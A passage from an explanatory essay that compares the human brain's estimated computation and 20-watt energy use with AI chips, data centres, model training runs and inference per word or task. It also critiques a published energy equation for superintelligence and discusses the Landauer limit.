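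The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, assuming that a well-designed system has computing power in proportion to its communication. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain's internal communication to be no better than that of a V100, a graphics chip that does 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark that measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow each second. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> links a second. Supercomputers do roughly 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they can follow, so a brain with the same ratio would do about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. There is no particular reason for brains and supercomputers to have the same ratio, and Carlsmith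 did not vet either estimate.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses, firing decisions and learning | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
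| Functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Limit | Ideal computer running on 20 watts | At most 10<sup>19</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10<sup>14</sup> or less |
| Communication | Links followed per second | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers.

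Neuroscience may also be too immature to support a firm estimate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how hard such work can be by applying standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose workings they could observe completely. The techniques revealed patterns but didn't explain how the chip processes information. Because the evidence is so thin, experts' estimates depend a good deal on whether they assume by default that simple models are enough or that biological detail matters.

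### Estimates since 2020

Recent work has mostly borrowed Carlsmith's number or adjusted it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, raises Carlsmith's figure about thirtyfold, to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient and AI may not be. The higher figure is therefore an estimate of what real AI systems are likely to need, rather than what would be enough with excellent software.

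*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> for the computation needed to match a brain and gives the range in the literature as 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. It attributes the spread to there being no standard answer to how much computation a brain does. The estimate rises by orders of magnitude if it includes slower chemical signals or the processing in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs.

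Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculate a much higher figure of 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. They propose that neurons work in ball-shaped groups, which store information as long repeating patterns of spikes. Their evidence comes from simulations of small groups, some with only five or ten neurons. The whole-brain estimate assumes that real neurons are organised this way, which the simulations can't establish, so it gives little reason to abandon the lower range.

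### An equation for the power of a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, approach the question through energy. They define a superintelligence as a machine significantly more intelligent than humans, and estimate its power by multiplying four terms:

*E*<sub>ASI</sub> = *E*<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*<sub>brain</sub> is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain does for the same computation, and they set it at 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to beat. Because humans achieve so much by working together, Stiefel and Coggan use the whole world population, 8 billion. Finally, *s* is how far the machine must surpass humanity. They choose 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third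 the size of a human's. The result is:

12 watts × (2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 3 = 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts

The United States could generate about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts in 2022. Stiefel and Coggan also consider a machine that only has to beat one person, with *G* set to 1. It would need 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, still some 800 times American capacity. They conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current kinds of computers. They don't think it is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines built more like living tissue might achieve it. In an earlier preprint, they had gone further and called energy a "hard limit".

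### Where the factor of 27 trillion comes from

Nearly all of the single-brain result comes from *f*. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brains in great biological detail. Its models divide each neuron into many compartments, each with its own ion channels, and track the supply of transmitter packets at each synapse.

According to Stiefel and Coggan, simulating 10 million cortical neurons took 270 kilowatts. A whole mouse brain has about 10 times as many neurons, and a human brain has about 1,000 times as many as a mouse brain, so they scaled the power up 10,000-fold to 2.7 gigawatts. They compared this with the brain's 12 watts and reported that the brain is 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> times more efficient.

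But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>, a quarter of the published figure. (Dividing by 3 watts would give 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>.)

The next step was to correct for speed. The simulation took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. Multiplying 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> by 30,000 gives the published *f* of 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, while the corrected ratio gives 6.75 × 10<sup>12</sup>. This lowers the headline result to 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts and the single-brain result to 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, which is still about 200 times American generating capacity. Correcting the mistake therefore doesn't make superintelligence feasible under the equation.

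A bigger problem is what the factor measures. Stiefel and Coggan describe it as the brain's efficiency compared with processors "running AI algorithms", but the Blue Brain computer was running a biological simulation. The simulation used about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for its 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain at normal speed, that becomes 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, which is more than 400 times the level that Carlsmith thought had less than a 10% chance of being necessary, and about 60 times what an ideal conventional computer could do on 20 watts. If the brain did as many ordinary operations as the simulation, it would break the Landauer limit. The simulation must be doing a lot of arithmetic that the brain doesn't need to do, unless the brain computes in a way that hardly ever erases information.

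### One brain on a current chip

Replacing the simulation with Carlsmith's estimate changes the single-brain result drastically. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can in theory do over 100 exaFLOP/s (10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. One chip therefore does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, enough to match one brain by Carlsmith's estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and newer chips do more work per watt. Stiefel and Coggan require the machine to be three times as capable as a person and assume that this takes three times the power, which brings the total to about 2.1 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses.

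| Computation for one brain | Power to match one brain | Power with *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate | 0.7 kilowatts | 2.1 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, top of the mechanistic range | 70 kilowatts | 210 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be needed | 700 megawatts | 2.1 gigawatts |
| Blue Brain simulation, arithmetic corrected | 81 terawatts | 240 terawatts |
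| Blue Brain simulation, as published | 320 terawatts | 970 terawatts |

The first three rows count only the chips, running at full speed. Cooling, networking and time spent waiting for data could multiply them several times. The first row can be checked against Stiefel and Coggan's own paper, which says the supercomputer Frontier uses 21 megawatts to do 1.685 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That works out at 12.5 kilowatts for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 37 kilowatts with *s* at 3. This is 26 billion times smaller than the answer Stiefel and Coggan published, even though Frontier is an older and more general-purpose machine. In the third row, a single mind would need a couple of very large power stations, which would be expensive, but an industrial country could afford them.

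Energy would still be an obstacle if the machine had to outthink 8 billion people at once. At 2.1 kilowatts per person, it would need 17 terawatts, about 14 times American generating capacity. But the equation simply adds up the efforts of 8 billion brains, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. Many people also do the same kinds of thinking. A machine could be far more capable than any person or research institute without replacing every brain on Earth.

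### Simulating a brain and doing its tasks

Stiefel and Coggan concede that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" whatever form the machine takes. Their whole argument depends on this premise, and they give several reasons for it.

Their first reason is that single neurons are complicated. Much of what goes on inside a neuron, from proteins changing shape to genes switching on and off, can affect its output, and they think that a network of highly simplified neurons will "certainly not suffice". They also believe that clever algorithms are too brittle to be truly intelligent. In their view, success at chess, navigating a maze or producing text shows only that machines can do well in limited domains, and is little evidence of a general ability to cope with the real world. Finally, they offer the analogy that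 a car is very different from an ox, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work with either.

The analogy supports the other side. The work needed to pull a cart depends on the cart, the road and the distance, and an engineer can calculate it without knowing anything about oxen. Stiefel and Coggan's method of getting *f* is like measuring the energy a computer uses to simulate an ox's muscles in detail, then taking that as the fuel a car would need. Similarly, a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers uses billions of neurons for minutes, and a detailed simulation of that person would take an enormous number of operations, but a pocket calculator gets the answer almost at once.

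Anders Sandberg, who has written widely on brain emulation, argued in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that the energy needs of an AI designed from scratch may have little to do with those of an emulated brain, because the AI could work directly with high-level representations instead of billions of neural firings. An emulated brain's energy needs would be a good guide to those of AI in general only if the human way of thinking were the most efficient, or at least the easiest to build.

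Stiefel and Coggan's argument from biological complexity is better, but it shows less than they need. A neuron may have thousands of interacting parts and do a job that a much simpler device could do, just as the chemistry of a muscle is more complicated than the pull it produces. Many of the processes they list keep the cell alive or change it slowly. The computation needed for the tasks depends on how much of this complexity affects other cells and changes the result, which nobody has measured.

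Large simulations show how much the required computation depends on the detail researchers include. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics chips and took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model had 8,600 times as many neurons as the Blue Brain simulation and ran about 460 times faster, but on different hardware and with much simpler neurons. An *f* derived from this model would be orders of magnitude smaller than one derived from Blue Brain, even though both are supposed to describe the same brain.

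Copying a brain's parts doesn't reproduce its abilities. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer that sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, set synapse strengths at random within a realistic range, and left out learning. The model's spike patterns resemble those of a resting brain, either healthy or epileptic, which may help researchers study disease. It has as many neurons as a person but no memories or skills, since these depend on how experience has adjusted particular synapses.

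AI has acquired abilities without first copying the brain. Scientists who work on brain emulation think emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists chess, Go, software development and parts of mathematics among the tasks on which AI has approached, matched or surpassed people. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that these are limited domains, but each new ability leaves fewer tasks that might require as much computation as a biological brain performs.

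Even people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon tend to reject the premise that it must use as much computation as the brain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is pessimistic about progress in chips, but it gives odds of over 99% that, if affordable human-level AI exists by 2043, it will be because engineers found a way to use far less computation than the brain does.

Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out precise biological detail might make a machine 1,000 times more efficient, but say that this would not solve the energy problem. For a machine that has to beat only one person, that gain would lower their published result to 0.97 terawatts, which is less than the United States can generate. With their arithmetic corrected, the result is 0.24 terawatts, a fifth of American capacity. They also invite readers to put revised values into the equation, but maintain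 that any reasonable ones would exceed the supply of a large industrial nation by orders of magnitude. That is false in the single-person case if the machine is 1,000 times more efficient, as they allow it might be.

A weaker version of the premise could still be true. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks, and that some of those tasks would use most of the brain's resources. If so, a machine would need about as much computation as the brain performs to match everything people can do, however good its software. For that amount, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is a far better guess than the computation needed to simulate the brain's ion channels.

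## Comparing a 20-watt brain with a data centre

By Carlsmith's central estimate, one 700-watt chip does enough computation to match a brain. The largest AI site has about 1.5 million times the power of that chip, and 50 million times that of a brain, because it does far more than run one mind. Dividing a site's power by a brain's therefore mixes several comparisons with very different answers.

Whether brains or machines are more efficient depends on how much energy each uses for the same piece of work. Energy is only a small part of the cost of that work, which also includes chips or wages. A data centre's total power limits how much computation engineers can put into one model or one problem, and perhaps how capable a machine they can build.

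### A whole site and one brain

The 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle would power 52 million brains, about the population of South Korea. Epoch AI's power figure covers only the computing hardware, so cooling and other overheads might add another fifth. It is also the hardware's maximum draw, and the site may often use less. Epoch AI thinks such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is precise enough for a comparison where the ratio is about 50 million.

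Comparing the site's power use with that of one person's brain is misleading, because the site can serve a huge number of people. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft staff, estimates that answering a billion chatbot queries a day takes 0.7 gigawatt-hours. At full capacity, New Carlisle would use 25 gigawatt-hours a day, enough for about 35 billion queries, or four for everyone on Earth. If a tenth of the queries needed long reasoning, it could answer about 15 billion a day.

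It makes more sense to compare all AI data centres with all human brains. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is less than a fifth of the 160 gigawatts that eight billion brains run on.

### Energy per word

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to slow one instance of a model to human speed, as Olin-Ammentorp (2025) did for conversation in *More than MACs*. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Olin-Ammentorp allows two tokens per word. On this basis, 12 language models running on Nvidia chips generally used less energy per word than a person.

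*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models on two generations of Nvidia chips. One was Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized language model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary conversation it used as little as 0.151 joules per token, or 0.3 joules per word. This covers only the AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates use about 40% of an AI data centre's power. The whole data centre would therefore use about 0.75 joules per word, an eighth of what a brain uses.

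Bigger models use more energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a model with over 200 billion parameters uses 0.31 watt-hours on a typical query, including cooling and other equipment. For a typical answer of 300 tokens, that is about 7.4 joules per word, slightly more than a brain uses. One instance talking at human speed would draw about 25 watts. If New Carlisle ran nothing else, it could run about 40 million such instances at once, so its power use per conversation would be roughly equal to a brain's, even though its total power use is 50 million times greater.

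Models have a clearer advantage in reading, because they can process all the words of a prompt in parallel but have to write their answers one token at a time. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 40 watt-hours for a query with 75,000 words of input, or about 2 joules per word. At 240 words a minute, a person would take more than five hours to read the same text, and their brain would use 104 watt-hours.

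The estimate of human energy use per word depends heavily on what it includes. During a conversation the brain also sees, keeps the body upright and regulates the heart. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of this because a brain can't switch it off. But hard thinking adds only about a watt to the brain's power use, so each spoken word may take as little as 0.3 joules of extra energy. Counting the whole body, at about 100 watts, raises the figure to 30 joules. Someone who writes 20 finished words a minute uses 60 joules of brain energy per word. Given this range, the evidence supports rough parity between brains and models and rules out a gap of many orders of magnitude in either direction.

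Brains still compare well with AI chips in operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp counts each spike that reaches a synapse as one operation, which gives the brain between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion, although some that use numbers with very few bits match or exceed that.

A model can use more energy per operation than a brain but less energy per word, because it does fewer operations per word. Qwen 3 32B does about 130 billion multiplications and additions for each word it writes. Between 20 and 200 trillion spikes reach the synapses of a person's brain in the time they take to say one word. This comparison is rough, because many of those spikes have nothing to do with the word, and a spike at a synapse isn't the same thing as a multiplication.

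### Why sharing a chip saves so much energy

Language models achieve these low figures only when many users share the same chips. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Once the parameters arrive, however, the chip can use them for many requests at the same time. Operators therefore collect requests into batches. Olin-Ammentorp's simple model of the saving amounts to:

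energy per token ≈ *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to load the parameters once, and *m* is the energy each request needs for its own computation. A request processed alone accounts for all of *k*, but in a batch of hundreds each request's share, *k*/*b*, is small and the energy per token approaches *m*.

Chung and colleagues found that the chip running Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with batches of 128 requests and 0.151 with batches of 512. Fitting the formula to these two points gives a *k* of about 10 joules and an *m* of 0.13. By this estimate, a chip serving only one user would use about 10 joules per token, or 20 per word. That is more than three times as much as a brain uses, even without counting the energy used by the rest of the site.

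Two points are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but direct comparisons also show a large energy saving. Oviedo and colleagues report that the language model Llama 3.1 70B used about 1 watt-hour per query in one test without batching and other standard optimisations. It used 0.05 watt-hours when measured under more realistic conditions. They conclude that widely cited public estimates of energy per query were 4 to 20 times too high.

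Batch size is limited because each user waits longer for the next token as the batch grows, and the chip has to keep a running record of every conversation in memory. When Qwen 3 32B works through hard problems, these records become so long that a chip can handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512. Operators also need enough customers to fill large batches. Uptime Institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) warns that published figures often assume busy, highly optimised hardware, while a company's own machines may stand idle for long periods.

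A brain serves one person and needs no batching, because the synapses that store what it has learned also compute. A data centre uses little energy per word only when it has a steady supply of users whose requests it can batch. A robot that carried its own large model and served only itself would lose most of that saving, which is one reason for interest in brain-inspired chips that keep memory and computation together.

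### Energy per finished task

Energy per finished task is a better test of efficiency than energy per word for work such as fixing a program, where most of the effort goes into deciding what to write. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in February 2026 that the fair comparison is between a person and a trained model answering the same question. He said AI has probably already caught up on that measure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*.

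Altman's figure for an average ChatGPT query, published in June 2025, is 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute. By this figure, ChatGPT uses less energy than a brain on any question that would take a person more than a minute, provided its answer is as good. Altman didn't explain where the figure came from, but Google's 0.24 watt-hours for a typical request to its Gemini model and the Microsoft estimate of 0.31 watt-hours are similar.

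Chung and colleagues found that models used 25 times as much energy per response when solving problems with reasoning switched on as in ordinary conversation. The models wrote about ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy because the batches were smaller. Our World in Data cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 50 watt-hours for a request to an AI agent that involves reasoning. This covers only the chips, so the whole data centre might use 125 watt-hours.

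The table shows how long a person takes to use the same amount of energy. The last column uses total US energy use per person, about 9.2 kilowatts, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. This includes heating, transport, factories and everything else that supports an American's life.

| Request | Energy | Brain, 20 watts | Whole body, 100 watts | Body and surroundings, 9.2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
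| Average ChatGPT query, Altman's figure | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Long reasoning query, Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| Agent request with reasoning, chips only | 50 Wh | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Agent request with reasoning, whole site | 125 Wh | 6.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 49 seconds |

The brain column is best for comparing two thinking devices, and the body column for comparing complete workers, since a brain can't work without a heart and lungs. Including the surroundings makes almost any machine look efficient, but it is a poor guide to how much energy automation saves, because a programmer whose work a machine takes over still eats, heats a home and travels. Automation may save little more than the energy for an office and a commute, and it adds the machine's electricity use. The last column also counts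 the energy in fuel before power stations turn it into electricity, which exaggerates human energy use relative to the machine's.

The energy needed for a finished job also includes failed attempts and human checking. Suppose an agent uses 125 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person spends half an hour checking each attempt. On average the job takes two attempts, which use 250 watt-hours of electricity plus 20 for the checker's brain. A 20-watt brain working alone would use more energy than that only if the job took it more than 13.5 hours.

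These figures will date quickly, because the energy AI uses per task is changing while the brain's efficiency stays the same. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also giving machines bigger jobs. Newer uses, such as agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, according to the same report.

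Energy use is a poor guide to cost. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range Epoch AI uses, the electricity for a 125-watt-hour request costs between 1 and 2.5 cents. The food that powers a brain for six hours is also cheap. An employer pays for a person's time and skill, and an AI company pays mostly for hardware, so a machine could use more energy than a person and still be much cheaper, or use less and be much more expensive.

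### Training a model and raising a person

Altman made his best-known remark on the subject at an event hosted by *The Indian Express* in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when he said that it "also takes a lot of energy to train a human", meaning some 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Altman had also called concern about AI's total electricity use fair, and said the world needs to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

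In the first 20 years of life, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours and a 100-watt body uses about 17.5. The figure for the body is a little high, because a child's body uses less than 100 watts for much of that time.

The best public estimate of the computation used to train a frontier model is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers seldom publish the details.

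Epoch AI estimates that the training used about 310 gigawatt-hours. Its calculation starts with an estimated 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each of which can draw 700 watts. It multiplies those hours by the peak power, then by 2.03 for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and losses, and takes three quarters of the total because chips seldom run at peak power. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it relies largely on vague public statements by xAI.

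| What counts on the human side | One person over 20 years | People who could grow up on Grok 4's training energy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 17.5 MWh | 17,700 |
| Body and American surroundings | 1,600 MWh | 190 |

One model therefore uses far more energy than one person, even when the person's total includes a share of all the energy used by the American economy. According to Olin-Ammentorp, 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

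The factor of 88,000 reflects differences in both the number of operations and the energy used per operation. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, it does about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 20 years. Grok 4's training took roughly 800 times as many operations, and each used about 110 times as much energy. This breakdown is rough because the estimate for the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the estimate is about right, Grok 4's training used more energy than the brain mainly because it took more computation.

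Counting only Grok 4's final training run also leaves out much of the work of developing a model. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI companies use far more computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models than on final training runs. At OpenAI and two Chinese companies, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took over 1,200 gigawatt-hours, as much as 350,000 brains use in 20 years.

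A more basic objection to counting food as training energy is that children use most of their energy to grow, move and stay alive, and would eat even if they learned nothing. People don't raise children to have questions answered, and they will go on raising them whether or not anyone trains a model, so a model's electricity adds to the world's energy use. This objection is strong when the remark is used to defend AI's environmental impact. It is weaker when the figures are used only to compare how much energy the two kinds of system need before they can do skilled work.

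### Evolution and copies

Altman also counted evolution. In his account, producing a modern human required the 100 billion people who came before. If they lived for 30 years on average and ran on 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, enough for more than eight million training runs like Grok 4's.

There is good reason to count some of this energy, because a newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by evolution, while a model usually starts training with random parameters. A child's 20 years of development are more like the last stage of training than the whole of it. But everyone alive shares that inheritance. Divided among eight billion people, the energy is about 330 megawatt-hours each. Adding the energy a person's brain uses during those 20 years still gives only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training energy.

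Models also depend on human evolution, because they learn from text that people wrote, on machines that people designed. Any energy counted for evolution should therefore be counted for both brains and models. Since that energy has already been used, it is reasonable to leave it out when deciding how to use energy today. Including evolution helps to explain why children learn so much from so little data, but it doesn't establish a particular number of joules to count.

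Copies make a bigger difference, because a company trains a model only once, however many instances it runs. The energy used to train Grok 4 would add 0.85 watt-hours to each query if the model answered a billion queries a day for a year. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for running the model brings the total to about 1.2 watt-hours per query.

The energy a person's brain uses while growing up can be spread over their working hours in the same way. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the brain's first 20 years add 44 watt-hours to each working hour. Running the brain through those 40 years, including nights, weekends and holidays, adds another 88. The total is about 130 watt-hours per hour worked, so 1.2 watt-hours is equivalent to around half a minute of a trained worker's brain. If experiments and failed models quadruple the energy needed for training, the figure rises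 to under two minutes.

So Altman's comparison works for a model that very many people use. If the model answered a thousandth as many queries, training would add 850 watt-hours to each, more than six hours of the same worker's brain. Whether training is an efficient use of energy depends more on how much useful work the model's copies do before a better model replaces them than on how training compares with a childhood.

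### How much power AI could have by 2030

The original comparison between a whole site and one brain is still useful, because an AI company can concentrate much of a site on one training run, while a brain is limited to the power its body supplies. At three quarters of full load, a site the size of New Carlisle would use as much energy in about two weeks as Grok 4's training did. Capability depends on whether enough power is available, so an energy requirement like the one from Stiefel and Coggan's equation is an obstacle only if it exceeds what people can supply.

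Epoch AI's ranking for November 2026 puts Colossus 2 (about 946 megawatts) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 megawatts) close behind New Carlisle. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Record computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt, according to Epoch AI. These two rates imply that computation per watt rises by about 40% a year.

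Forecasts for the end of the decade differ. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. It expects AI-focused centres to triple their use to about 465 terawatt-hours, an average of 53 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity is plausible worldwide by 2030, including more than 50 in the United States. Ostrovsky calculates that if present trends continue, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts. Capacity is higher than average use, which explains some of the gap, but Epoch AI also expects faster growth.

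The IEA is cautious because grid connections are slow, manufacturers can't keep up with orders for gas turbines, and a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Companies are trying to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants, which could power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. But these plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to provide reliable power as its load varies. Only about a fifth of these projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

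Ostrovsky is more optimistic, because power is cheap compared with chips. The Grok 4 estimates support this. Epoch AI estimates that the training cost $490 million, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million at its range of prices. A company that can afford the hardware can therefore pay a high price for electricity. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. However, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

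The grid may also have more room than its peak demand suggests. If data centres partly shut down at the busiest times, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%, American grids could supply them with another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

If trends continue, a single training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, as much power as 500 million brains. The largest American power plant can generate only about 7 gigawatts. Ostrovsky expects companies to work around this limit by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay larger models, or make them more expensive, than to prevent them.

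## How close the brain comes to physical limits on efficiency

A company that can't get more electricity can still get more computation if its chips do more work per joule. How far chips can improve depends partly on physics, and people often use the 20-watt brain as a yardstick. A machine that matches the brain's efficiency will have little left to gain if the brain is already close to the physical limit, but could still improve greatly if the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows.

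### The least heat a computer can release

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat a computer can release when it erases a bit. The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* that this limit follows from the definitions of entropy and temperature.

Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For *n* equally likely states it is *k* ln *n*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is *k* ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy: adding entropy *S* to surroundings at temperature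 *T* takes energy *TS*. The Landauer limit for each erased bit is therefore:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

The brain loses heat to blood and skull at about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit there must release at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of heat this small. Physicists used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

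At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If the average neuron fires once a second, spikes reach synapses 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. Dividing 20 watts by these rates gives 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules for each synaptic event, or roughly 7 million to 70 million times the limit. The audit of the brain's ion pumps gives a similar result. One molecule of ATP supplies about 28 times the Landauer limit, so the 164,000 molecules that a synapse uses to send one packet of transmitter supply about 4.6 million times the limit.

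But a synaptic event does more than erase one bit. The synapse scales the incoming signal by its stored strength, adds the result to the receiving neuron's voltage, and sometimes changes its strength. How inefficient the brain is depends on the minimum energy needed for all these operations.

Riedel thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to be near the physical limit on efficiency. Much of the brain's heat comes from keeping cells alive. Even the nerves that carry a simple command, such as kicking a leg, use far more energy than the number of bits would require, apparently because a nerve has so many moving parts that it needs a lot of redundancy. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. No useful general-purpose computer comes close to the limit either, and Riedel thinks getting close is so hard that brains probably haven't done it.

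### Half a million times the limit, or ten

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physical limits allow. He compared neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the body's ATP. The enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Brains are much younger, and they have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane after every spike. He concluded that an AI could in principle compute far more efficiently than a brain.

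Half a million is much less than 7 to 70 million, but it would be about right if doing the work of one synaptic event required 13 to 130 erasures, which is reasonable for multiplying two small numbers.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size, because *kT* ln 2 leaves out three things that a real device has to spend energy on.

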